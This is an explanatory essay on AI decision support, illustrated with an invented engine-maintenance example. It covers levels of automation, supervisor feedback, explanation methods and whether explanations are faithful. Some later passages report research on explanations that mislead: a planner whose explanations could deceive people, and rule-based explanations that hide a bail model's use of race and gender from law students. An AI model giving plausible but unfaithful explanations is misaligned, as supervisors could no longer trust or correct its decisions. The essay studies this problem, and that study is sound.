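# Explanation and learning from supervisor feedback in AI decision support

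## Recommendations, supervisors and the feedback loop

A decision-support system is software that helps a person make a decision without taking it over. Doctors use such systems in diagnosis, banks in lending and engineers in maintenance. Some recommend a single option, give reasons for it and learn from the person's response. A recommendation here is a decision that a machine proposes and that takes effect only if a human accepts it or does not veto it. The person who accepts, changes or rejects it is called the supervisor, or the operator in settings such as a cockpit or a control room.

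For example, an airline might use AI decision support to monitor its engines. Sensors record temperatures, pressures, vibration and fuel flow. After each flight, the system reads the data and recommends either grounding the aircraft for inspection or clearing it to fly. A maintenance supervisor then accepts the recommendation or overrides it by choosing the other option. In this example, the system is right in 80 of 100 cases.

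A supervisor who accepts all 100 recommendations makes 80 right decisions. There are only two options, so overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right decision, and a supervisor who overrode exactly the 20 wrong ones would get all 100 right. Overriding 20 cases at random is worse than never intervening, because on average 16 of those overrides would reject a right recommendation and 4 would correct a wrong one, leaving 68 right decisions. Overrides increase the number of right decisions only if more than half of them correct wrong recommendations.

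The airline is invented, but researchers have proposed systems similar to its own. *AviationLMM* (2026), a design for a large aviation model, would combine engine sensor data with maintenance logs and borescope images (taken by a camera probe inside the engine) to forecast remaining life, attribute faults and suggest parts. *A model agnostic eXplainable AI based fuzzy framework* (2025) uses a NASA dataset of engine sensor readings to predict when an ageing engine will need maintenance, and ranks the sensors by how much they contribute to the prediction.

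### Levels of automation

Decision support differs from a system that acts alone in who makes the final decision, and engineers have long treated this difference as a matter of degree. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of AI agents, traces the idea to a ten-level scale that Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the scale in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), which is still the usual reference.

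The scale runs from a computer that offers no help to one that makes every decision, acts, and ignores the human. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) includes a version for ships that gives the steps between. The computer first offers a complete set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion, and at higher levels it can also act. Four adjacent steps in the middle matter most for a system that makes recommendations.

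| The machine's part | In the engine example | If the supervisor does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests one option | The system recommends grounding and the supervisor writes the order | No order goes out |
| Acts if approved | The supervisor approves and the system issues the order | No order goes out |
| Acts unless vetoed | The system announces a grounding and issues the order after a fixed delay | The grounding goes ahead |
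| Acts and reports | The system issues the order, then informs the supervisor | The grounding stands |

A distracted supervisor who doesn't respond blocks the action if the system needs approval, but lets it through if the system acts unless vetoed. The choice of rule also affects what the system can learn, because a missing veto may mean that the supervisor agreed or that nobody looked. A system that acts and then reports no longer makes recommendations, since its decision takes effect before the supervisor hears of it.

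The 2000 paper also split the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each to a different degree. The airline's system collects and analyses data without human help, but it only suggests an action and leaves the physical work to mechanics. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a better model need not be more independent. They sort agents by the user's role, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. The airline could use the same engine model under any of the arrangements in the table.

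Europe's aviation safety regulator, EASA, based its own categories on the 2000 paper in its *Concept Paper: guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024). The categories depend on authority, which EASA defines as "the ability to make decisions without the need for approval" from the other party. At Level 1, the human keeps full authority. At Level 2, the system decides or acts automatically while a human monitors it and can intervene. At Level 3, the human steps in only when alerted, or is absent. The proposed third issue of the concept paper (EASA, 2026) extends the guidance to Level 3.

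One of EASA's worked cases is similar to the engine example. Software would mark suspect areas in thermal images of an aircraft's structure and help an inspector decide whether the structure is sound, has damage within permitted limits, or needs repair or a closer look. The inspector still decides and signs off, so EASA classes the system as Level 1B, decision support. A corrosion predictor that reports risk without suggesting an action would be one level lower, at 1A.

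These scales describe a formal division of labour but are a weaker guide to behaviour. In a reply to fellow human-factors researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree that such models may not describe what operators do in complex systems, and that their predictions often fail to match observation. For example, a supervisor who approves every recommendation within two seconds has almost no influence on the result, despite having full formal authority.

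### One turn of the loop

Each case passes through the same sequence: input, recommendation, explanation, the supervisor's response, the outcome, and an update of the model.

The input is the sensor record of a flight. It goes into a model, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. Here the function turns sensor readings into a probability that the engine needs grounding. A training program, rather than a person, tunes the numbers on past cases. Each case is paired with a label, the answer that the model ought to give for that case, which here is either "ground" or "clear". Training pushes the model to reproduce its labels whether or not they are correct, so it matters a good deal who or what supplied them.

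A model usually produces a confidence score with its answer, a number that expresses how strongly its output favours that answer. A score of 0.9 for "ground" should mean that about nine in ten engines given that score need grounding, but many models produce scores that are too high or too low. Each score applies to a single case, whereas the figure of 80 in 100 describes the system's whole record, in which some recommendations may have a score of 0.55 and others 0.98.

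A further rule turns scores into a recommendation, and it need not pick the most probable answer. *Scalable and Data-Driven Decision Support in the Maintenance, Repair, and Overhaul Process* (Zhu, Ebel and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for gas-turbine repair, built at the Technical University of Berlin with a co-author at Siemens Energy. For each damaged part, the system recommends using it as it is, reworking it or scrapping it. Because too lenient a recommendation can wreck a turbine, the system chooses the most serious option whose probability passes a threshold. In the paper's example, the model gives 40% to using the part, 22% to rework and 38% to scrap, so a 30% threshold leads to a recommendation to scrap. An engineer who saw only "scrap" would not know that the model had given another option a higher probability. On data from a gas-turbine company, the threshold rule cut the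 share of recommendations that were too lenient from 8.0% to 5.0%. The F1 score, an accuracy measure that penalises both false alarms and misses, fell by 0.5% to 88.5%.

The system then gives an explanation, which is meant to tell the supervisor why it recommended this option and not another. The explanation may be a list of the readings that most influenced the recommendation, or the confidence score itself. Zhu and colleagues chose decision trees, models that work through a chain of simple tests on the data, because a person can follow the chain. Other systems produce explanations in prose with a language model, which learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write fluent answers to questions. *Prescriptive Agents based on RAG for Automated Maintenance (PARAM)* (2025) describes one such system, which retrieves relevant documents when it detects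 an anomaly and turns the findings into a prioritised maintenance plan.

Suppose the airline's system recommends grounding an aircraft and explains that the exhaust temperature has jumped since the previous flight. The supervisor knows that mechanics replaced the temperature sensor overnight and that new sensors of this type tend to read high, and therefore clears the aircraft. This override is supervisor feedback, which includes any response the machine can learn from, such as an acceptance, a correction, a rating or a criticism of the reasons. The supervisor could have given more informative feedback by also telling the system to distrust the temperature reading. According to *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022), an overview of the field, the main attraction of explanations during learning is that the user sees the machine's reasoning and gives it better-informed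 feedback in return.

The outcome is known only later, if at all. When the supervisor grounds an aircraft, mechanics open the engine and see whether it has a fault. If the supervisor clears it, the flight is usually uneventful, which is only weak evidence that the engine was sound. Grounding an aircraft therefore gives much better evidence than clearing it, and some of the 20 wrong recommendations may never be discovered.

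Last, the case joins the training data and the developers update the model. In the turbine system, an engineer who disagrees with a prediction enters a correction, and the system stores it beside the original prediction. The developers use these corrections to fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training from its current state. They can also retrain it from scratch at intervals. Before this system existed, engineers used a slower feedback loop in which they decided the unusual cases themselves, recorded their decisions, and revised the repair manual every one or two years.

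Zhu and colleagues based their design on interviews with practitioners, who wanted suggestions they could revise, models that incorporate their feedback, and reasoning they could understand. The published tests cover prediction quality and response time. Zhu and colleagues consider the reasoning understandable because the models are decision trees, but they report no test of whether the explanations improved engineers' judgments or whether engineers' corrections improved the model. The work seems to date from 2022, and a system built now might well use a less transparent model.

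### Two learners with different information

Supervisors learn about the model while it learns from them. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, describe this as co-adaptation, in which people change how the AI behaves and adjust their own methods and goals to it. *Socioduality* (2026) summarises a study by Te'eni and colleagues (2023) that followed experts and machine-learning models through several rounds of classification, with feedback from each side shaping the other's next round. *Socioduality* also warns that mutual updating can end in divergence or stagnation as easily as in agreement.

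The supervisor and the model also learn at different speeds. A supervisor can change their opinion of the system after one bad recommendation, while the model does not change until its next update. After that update, what the supervisor has learned about where the system fails may be out of date.

The model and the supervisor also learn from different material. The model has the sensor history of a whole fleet, more than anyone could read. The supervisor knows that a sensor was replaced overnight, has heard a pilot mention an odd noise, and has seen the engine with its cowling open. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) treats information that only the person has as a possible source of better joint decisions, but notes that people often have no clear idea which facts the model already has. A supervisor who does not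 know whether the sensor replacement is in the data cannot tell whether the recommendation accounts for it.

How much the pair can gain depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose the supervisor, judging alone, would also be wrong in 20 of the 100 cases. If the machine is wrong in the same 20, the two always agree and neither can correct the other. If the machine is wrong in a different 20, they disagree in 40 cases and one of them is right each time, so a supervisor who could tell which would get all 100 right. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, prove more generally that when the AI's errors are negatively correlated with the human's, so that one tends to be right where the other is wrong, a decision maker can find strategies that guarantee an improvement even without knowing exactly how good each side's information is. They start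 from the premise that people routinely fail to achieve this gain in practice.

The common phrase "human in the loop" obscures many of these distinctions. Natarajan and colleagues reserve it for systems in which the AI decides and people supply corrections, such as a video recommender. They use "AI in the loop" for systems in which a person decides and the AI assists. They argue that accuracy alone is the wrong measure for these systems, because their effect depends on how the person responds to the output. The engine system is of this second kind, so its accuracy of 80 in 100 does not determine how many aircraft are correctly grounded or cleared.

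Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase for a different reason. They argue that a learning loop, in which human feedback improves a model, does not safeguard the decision at hand. They would ask instead what the person can see, when the person can intervene and whether intervening changes anything. For example, an override that only helps retrain the model next month does not protect an aircraft today; it must also stop the current order. They add that such learning systems are nowhere near deployment in consequential settings. That claim looks too sweeping given the turbine system, although the paper on it reports tests on industrial data and no results from everyday use.

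Whether such an arrangement works depends on three questions, one of which is what an explanation must do. It could give the true cause of the recommendation, persuade the supervisor, or help the supervisor catch the 20 wrong cases, and an explanation that does one of these may fail at the others. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded its explainable AI programme in the hope that explanations would help people use AI well.

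When a supervisor overrides a recommendation, the machine can learn from the override alone that the supervisor preferred the other option, but not why, or whether the supervisor was right.

The remaining question is whether the supervisor's trust becomes calibrated, meaning that it matches what the machine can do. In a paper for a September conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that operators may trust AI outputs too much or too little. Its earlier concept paper gives an example of excessive trust from the thermal-imaging case, in which an inspector who has grown confident in the software could check an area less thoroughly than before because the software has marked no defect there.

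## What counts as explaining a recommendation

A supervisor who asks why the system wants to ground an aircraft usually has an alternative in mind, such as clearing it. People also do this when they ask each other for explanations. Most AI researchers were relying on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, so Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, drew on more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to describe how people explain things to each other. Miller treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Such answers are contrastive, selective, causal and fitted to the listener.

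Explanations are contrastive in that people ask why one thing happened rather than another. Philosophers call the thing that happened the fact and the alternative the foil. People often leave the foil unstated, but the answer depends on it. In Miller's example, Elizabeth opens a door because she is hot. That explains why she opened it rather than leaving it shut, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either.

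The supervisor could have several foils in mind. They could be asking why the system grounded this aircraft instead of clearing it, why it cleared a sister aircraft this morning but not this one, or why it cleared this aircraft yesterday but not today. If this aircraft and its sister vibrate equally but only this one has hot oil, oil temperature explains why the system treated them differently, even if vibration contributed more to the grounding. Some philosophers whom Miller cites deny that every why-question has a foil. They think people also ask out of curiosity, and then want the whole chain of causes.

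People also select which causes to mention, since an event may have countless causes and a good explainer picks one or two. A foil, the alternative that the event is compared with, makes this easier because only the differences between the two matter. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of spiders, beetles, bees and flies. It can explain why it labelled a picture "spider" rather than "beetle" by pointing to the eight legs, without mentioning eyes or wings.

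People generally find causes more satisfying than statistics. "Most engines of this age need inspection" is a weak explanation without the reason they need it. An explanation also depends on what the explainer believes the listener already knows. A supervisor who has just studied the vibration chart gains little from hearing that vibration is high.

These findings are about the explanations people ask for and accept, which are not always the ones that help them decide well. Miller notes that if a system is meant to win trust, a convincing explanation might work better than the true cause.

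### Things that resemble an explanation

Interfaces often show other information in the place where an explanation would go.

| What the system shows | Engine example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | "Ground rather than clear, because vibration is far above the fleet average" | Why did the system recommend this? |
| Justification | "A failed bearing can destroy the engine, so grounding is the safe choice" | Why would this be a good decision? |
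| Confidence score | "Ground: 0.55" | How strongly does the output favour this option? |
| Description of the whole model | "The model uses vibration, oil temperature and service history" | How does the model work in general? |
| Known weaknesses | "The model is unreliable just after a sensor replacement" | When does the model tend to fail? |

The difference between an explanation and a justification matters most when the system has used a bad reason. A system could use sound engineering arguments to justify grounding an aircraft when it actually based the decision on the aircraft's serial number. A description of the whole model is the same for every aircraft, so on its own it cannot show why the system grounded one and cleared another.

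A confidence score or a list of weaknesses may still help a supervisor more than an explanation does. The supervisor who knows about last night's sensor replacement would probably find the warning in the last row more useful than any explanation of the vibration reading.

### Four forms of explanation on one engine

Haag's (2026) meta-analysis of experiments, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, sorts explanations by the question a user would ask the model. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) Feature attributions answer "why?", counterfactuals answer "how could the answer change?", and similar cases answer "what else is like this?" Systems can also give their reasons in prose.

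Suppose the engine model has three inputs, or features, and adds up their effects. Its average output across the fleet is 0.10, and the system recommends grounding when the output is above 0.50.

| Input | This engine | Fleet average | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (average output) | | | | 0.10 |
| Vibration | 8 mm/s | 3 mm/s | 0.07 per mm/s | +0.35 |
| Oil temperature | 105 °C | 90 °C | 0.01 per °C | +0.15 |
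| Recent service (yes = 1, no = 0) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Total | | | | 0.55 |

The last column is a feature attribution, which divides the output among the inputs. Vibration contributed most to putting this engine over the threshold, while the recent service lowered the output slightly. Each contribution is the input's weight multiplied by its difference from the fleet average. A real model would need a further step to keep its outputs between 0 and 1.

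Most models do more than add up the separate effects of their inputs, which makes credit harder to divide. Suppose a model raises its output by 0.40 only when vibration and oil temperature are both high. If we start with an average engine and raise vibration first, the output doesn't change until we also raise oil temperature, which then gets credit for the full 0.40. In the opposite order, vibration gets all the credit. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages over the possible orders and gives each input 0.20. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) compares this to a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. The rule credits each employee with the average amount by which their presence raises the profit.

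The general formula for the contribution of input $i$ is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all inputs, and $S$ is any group of them that leaves out $i$. The term $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the inputs in $S$ keep their actual values and typical values replace the rest. The bracket is therefore the change that input $i$ makes when it joins the group. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. For a linear model like the one in the table, with the fleet averages as the typical values, the sum reduces to

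$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight, $x_i$ the engine's reading and $\bar{x}_i$ the fleet average. For vibration this gives 0.07 × (8 − 3) = 0.35.

Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the popular method SHAP on this formula in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values meet three conditions. One is that the contributions and the baseline add up exactly to the model's output. An earlier method, LIME, fits a simple additive model to the complex model's behaviour near the case being explained. With its usual settings, LIME can break at least one of these conditions.

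The proof does not determine what the engine should be compared with. Suppose the airline compares it with engines of the same age, which vibrate at 7 mm/s on average but otherwise match the fleet. The baseline rises to 0.38 and vibration's contribution falls to 0.07, although the model, the engine and the total of 0.55 have not changed. Chen and colleagues warn that the choice of baseline strongly affects attributions and that the criteria for choosing one can be unclear. In Miller's terms, the baseline acts as a foil. A supervisor who doesn't know which baseline the designers chose may misread the numbers.

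If oil pressure tends to move with oil temperature, some versions of the Shapley value give oil pressure part of the credit even when the model never uses it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that the guarantee of zero credit for an unused input holds for SHAP's "interventional" variant but not for the "observational" one, which takes account of correlations. Exact calculation also takes a lot of computation, since 30 inputs form more than a billion groups. Most software therefore estimates the values or uses shortcuts for particular kinds of model.

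A counterfactual explanation gives a small change to the inputs that would have produced a different recommendation. This engine is 0.05 over the threshold, and the system would have cleared it if the oil had been 5 °C cooler or vibration about 0.72 mm/s lower. Which change is smaller depends on how one compares degrees with millimetres per second. If oil temperature normally varies by about 10 °C across the fleet and vibration by about 1 mm/s, the oil change is smaller, even though vibration's attribution is more than twice that of oil temperature.

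The counterfactual can be useful to someone who has information the model lacks. A supervisor who knows that the oil sensor reads 6 °C too high can see that the correct reading would have given an output of 0.49 and that the system would have cleared the aircraft. However, the counterfactual changes only the model's input, and actually cooling the oil would not repair a worn bearing.

A system can explain a recommendation by showing similar past cases for the supervisor to compare with the current one. It might find the three earlier flights with the closest readings and report that mechanics found a worn bearing after two of them and no fault after the other. The supervisor may remember that both faulty engines were of an older type. The value of the comparison depends on how the designers measure similarity. If a separate search finds the cases after the system has made its recommendation,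 they may have played no part in it.

A written rationale gives the reasons in sentences: "Vibration is well above the fleet average and the oil is hot. The recent service makes a fault less likely, but not by enough to clear the aircraft." This form is the easiest to adapt to a particular reader, but it leaves out the numbers, so the supervisor cannot see how close the decision was.

Written rationales are much older than language models. MYCIN, a 1970s program, applied about 400 if-then rules to advise doctors on treating infections. *Explanation Capabilities of Production-Based Consultation Systems* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how doctors could question it with the commands WHY and HOW. In the paper's sample consultation, MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program replies that it is trying to find the organism's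 category. It lists what it has established, including the organism's shape and its reaction to a standard stain, and prints the rule it is testing. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule gives strong evidence (0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1) for one family of bacteria.

Typing WHY again moves up to the larger goal, identifying the organism, and typing HOW moves down to the grounds for a fact. If the doctor asks how MYCIN established the organism's need for oxygen, it cites a rule. If the doctor asks about the stain, it replies that the doctor supplied that result in answer to question 11. MYCIN could also explain why it had not reached a conclusion, by finding the rules that would have led there and reporting what blocked each one. It produced these answers by translating its own rules and records into English, so the answers stayed close to the reasoning behind the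 advice. When a language model writes a rationale for another model's output, the rationale has no such link to the other model's reasoning unless the designers build one.

Haag found that the choice among attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not by itself significantly change how well people performed.

### Explaining a plan

Some systems recommend a plan, which is a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. Once the aircraft is grounded, the airline's system might propose opening the cowling, inspecting the bearing, replacing it, testing the engine on the ground and returning the aircraft to service. A list of influential sensor readings would not explain why the steps come in this order.

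*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) surveys ways to answer questions about plans. If the supervisor asks why a step is there, the system can trace how that step leads to the goal. For example, opening the cowling gives access to the bearing, which makes the inspection possible, and so on. If no plan can reach the goal, the system can look for a change to the starting situation that would make the goal reachable, such as having a spare bearing in stock.

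The supervisor may also ask why the system did not choose another plan, such as flying to the main base and doing the repair there. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats this question as an extra constraint. The planner must find a plan that includes the flight. The supervisor then compares this plan with the original and might find that it takes two days longer.

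Sometimes a machine and a human disagree about a plan because they disagree about the world. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) argues that the machine should then explain the relevant difference between its model and the human's. A model here describes the starting situation, the goal, and each action's cost, requirements and effects.

In one example, a robot has to carry a block to another place. It must tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may fall over. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck, move and put the block down. A person who doesn't know about the balance problem expects it to skip the tuck. The shortest explanation that resolves the disagreement is that moving requires a tucked arm. Once the person adds this fact to their own model, the robot's plan is the best one in that model too.

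The machine starts with a plan that is optimal in its own model. It then searches for changes to the human's model that bring the plan closer to optimal there. Every change must agree with the machine's own model, and an explanation is complete if the plan becomes optimal in the changed human model.

A complete explanation can stop working when the person learns something new. Suppose they later find out that the robot must also crouch before moving, but don't know that tucking the arm already lowers the body. The plan would look wrong again because they would expect a separate crouching step. A longer explanation avoids this by including both the crouching requirement and the fact that tucking the arm meets it. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction from the machine's model can undo it.

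They tested the method on standard planning problems, creating each "human" model by deleting parts of the machine's model at random. In a problem set about a planetary rover, the two models differed in ten places, and the shortest complete explanations covered only one or two of those differences. In a logistics set with five differences, they covered four or five, so they left out little or nothing. On one problem, the search for an explanation took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. These tests measured the length of the explanations and the speed of the search, not whether people understood the explanations, but the 2020 survey reports user studies in which people could correctly judge a plan from such explanations.

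The main practical obstacle is that the machine needs a model of the person's beliefs, which the 2017 experiments assumed it had. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) suggests approximating this model from past interactions. The method was originally for settings where the result of every action is certain, but *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes versions for uncertain outcomes and for logic programs.

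The method also moves the human's model toward the machine's, even when the machine's is wrong. With the sensor that mechanics replaced overnight, "the exhaust temperature has jumped" correctly identifies a difference between the two models, but the supervisor should not accept the correction. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for a further exchange in which the human corrects the machine's model instead. They also point out that a planner allowed to give explanations that contradict its own model could use them to deceive people.

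### Hard cases

Suppose the system correctly recommends grounding an aircraft with a cracked engine blade, but gives as its reason that the aircraft had parked at gate 12. If the gate number made the system more likely to recommend grounding, perhaps because many faulty aircraft in the training data had parked there, this reason explains the recommendation. It is a bad justification, but it shows the supervisor that the system was right by luck. If the gate number had no effect, the stated reason does not explain the recommendation, even though the recommendation was correct.

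A complete trace of the model's calculations contains the full cause of the recommendation, but a supervisor could not read it in a lifetime. Miller calls displaying a causal chain "causal attribution" and argues that it is not the same as giving an explanation, even if the reader could in principle work one out from it. What counts as an explanation therefore depends on the audience, since part of the same trace could explain the output to a developer looking for a bug. The 2020 survey similarly notes that formal proofs that a planning problem has no solution are too complicated for end users but help designers find errors.

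A bare probability, such as 0.55 for grounding, is not an explanation on Miller's account because it gives no cause and no contrast. But it does show that the decision was close, which "vibration is high" does not. Miller's remark that probabilities "probably don't matter" is about what people find satisfying as an explanation. A supervisor with time to double-check only a few recommendations might still reasonably prefer the number.

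### Evidence in place of a recommendation

All of these forms explain an answer that the machine has already given. Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that this is the wrong starting point for many important decisions. People often ignore recommendations or follow them blindly, and many pay little attention to the explanations. A recommendation also draws attention to one option, and the usual explanation supports that option without giving the case against it.

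Miller compares two friends. Bluster always tells you what to decide and defends that advice, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives evidence for and against it. Miller wants decision support to work like Prudence and calls this approach evaluative AI. The machine may narrow the options, but the person chooses which to examine and makes the judgment.

In a sketch of a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, the tool narrows seven possible diagnoses to three. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's colour, scarring, bleeding and position on the back support that diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a working tool of this kind for skin images. Miller also cites a study of trainee anaesthetists. Those who fixed on one idea did poorly, and those who kept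 an open mind did not do much better. Trainees who quickly formed a hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions.

The proposal changes less when there are only two options. In the engine example, vibration and oil temperature are evidence for grounding, and the recent service is evidence for clearing. The attribution already contains all three. If the interface still showed the numbers and the threshold, a supervisor could add up the numbers, compare the total with the threshold, and recover the recommendation.

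Experiments give the idea some support. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that people decided more accurately with evidence for and against each hypothesis than with a recommendation or with an explanation alone. They also relied less on the machine. However, underreliance (going against the machine when it was right) was slightly higher than with the recommendation.

Miller raises several objections to the proposal. People who skip explanations may skip evidence too, although control over what they examine might encourage them to engage. Weighing evidence also takes more effort, and users may like it less. When Miller described the two friends in a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster, but Prudence is easier to prefer in a lecture than at the end of a shift. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) likewise accepts that people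 may prefer simple recommendations. It favours the evidence-based approach where the stakes are considerable and the decision maker has time, which an airline supervisor with forty aircraft to release before morning may not have.

Withholding the recommendation can also deprive the supervisor of useful information. If the machine is right in 80 of 100 cases and the supervisor alone in 70, a supervisor who weighs the evidence themselves could easily do worse than one who accepts every recommendation. Miller acknowledges that recommendations may work better for decisions made at scale.

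A machine that makes no recommendation gets no acceptances or overrides, so it would have to learn from the supervisor's final choice and the reasons for it. Miller suggests recording the decision, the rejected alternatives and the evidence on both sides, including any evidence that the supervisor had and the machine did not. In the engine case, that record would include the overnight sensor replacement.

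## Whether the explanation gives the machine's actual reasons

The explanation "vibration is far above the fleet average" may not give the actual reason the system recommended grounding, though a supervisor who reads it will normally assume that it does. An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the recommendation, and plausible if a human finds it convincing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful, and whether or not the model was right.

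Suppose again that the system grounds an aircraft because it parked at gate 12. An explanation that cites the gate is faithful, but no engineer would find it convincing. Most engineers would believe an explanation that cites vibration, but it is unfaithful if the vibration reading had no effect on the output.

Developers can unintentionally build systems whose explanations are convincing but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a text generator that is separate from the model making the prediction and learns from explanations people have written. It learns to produce what a person would write about a case, regardless of what the model calculated. They imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying reasons to be the model's own. They argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation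 may be the worst possible result in that setting.

They also argue that people cannot measure faithfulness by rating explanations. Raters who already understand the model would not need the explanation, and raters who don't understand it can only report whether the explanation sounds right.

### Testing an explanation against the model

Nobody can look up a complex model's true reasons, so researchers treat an explanation as a claim about how the model behaves and test that claim.

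The simplest test is to remove or change the factor that the explanation cites. In the earlier engine example, the output was 0.55, of which vibration contributed 0.35. If we replace the vibration reading with the fleet average, the output falls to 0.20 and the system clears the aircraft, as the explanation implies it should. Conversely, removing the inputs that the explanation treats as irrelevant should leave the recommendation unchanged.

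This test can reject a good explanation. For example, a model might ground an aircraft when either vibration or oil temperature is high. If both are high, removing the vibration reading doesn't change the decision, even though that reading alone was enough to ground the aircraft. Jacovi and Goldberg note that the test assumes each input contributes independently of the others. Removing a reading can also create a combination that no real engine produces, and the model may change its output because the input is strange. The test also covers only the factors that someone thought to remove, so it will miss any influence the gate number has if nobody tries changing it.

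Another test is whether the explanation helps someone predict what the model will do when the input changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Google's Gemma-3-27B model was explaining a script with a function called randomNum(max, min). The model said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but it actually returns 2 to 11. The proposed explanation was that the parameter names caused the mistake. If so, neutral names should prevent it. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 attempts with the original names and in 1 of 30 with the names "a" and "b".

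Karvonen and colleagues collected thousands of such experiments and used them to grade three tools that read a language model's internal activity. Another AI model saw a transcript and had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions over those it made from the transcript alone. The tools' reports usually mentioned both the feature the edit targeted and the behaviour. However, when the edit did change the behaviour, one tool's reports described the feature as the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

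An explanation can pass a prediction test and still be wrong about how the system reached its recommendations. If a system grounds aircraft parked at gate 12, and the aircraft parked there happen to be exactly the ones that vibrate, the explanation "the system grounds vibrating aircraft" will predict every recommendation correctly until a vibrating aircraft parks somewhere else. The test result therefore depends on which details of the cases the testers change. It also depends on who makes the predictions, since an expert may guess the system's answer from the case alone and learn nothing from the explanation.

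Researchers also check whether similar cases with similar outputs get similar explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this check more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, because a proof would have to cover a huge number of inputs. They expect that almost any method will fail somewhere, since an explanation simplifies the model and loses information. They would rather measure how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, than declare it faithful or not.

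### Explanations built from outside the model

LIME and many versions of SHAP work from outside the model. They feed it altered inputs, record the outputs and describe the pattern. Other methods fit a short list of rules to the model's outputs. Developers often judge these simple descriptions by their fidelity, the share of cases in which the description gives the same answer as the model.

An explanation can have high fidelity without using the same inputs as the model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with two features that always have the same value. The model uses one and the explanation cites the other, so they agree on every case. With the engine data, a rule about vibration could match every past recommendation of a model that uses only the gate.

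An explanation can also cite a factor that the machine doesn't use. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and alleged that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin (2018) replies in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that COMPAS may use only age, criminal history and other factors correlated with race. If so, the linear model could fit the scores fairly well even though it includes an input that COMPAS never receives.

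An outside explanation may also leave out too much to be useful. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that most affected a classifier's output. Rudin shows two maps for a photograph of a husky, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one of the evidence for "transverse flute". They look almost the same, so the map for the correct label shows which parts of the image mattered but not why the network classified it as a husky.

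Lakkaraju and Bastani tested whether such explanations can mislead people with relevant knowledge. They first asked 47 law students which facts a model for bail decisions should and should not use. The students most wanted to exclude race and gender, and most wanted to include previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted included. They also wrote three rule-based explanations of the model, all with similar fidelity.

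Forty-one of these students took part in the main experiment. Each saw either the model's real rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Agreement with the model | Would deploy it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | Included | Left out | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with all four facts | Included | Included | 98.9% | 10% |
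| Explanation with none of them | Left out | Left out | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation with only the approved facts | Left out | Included | 98.2% | 88% |

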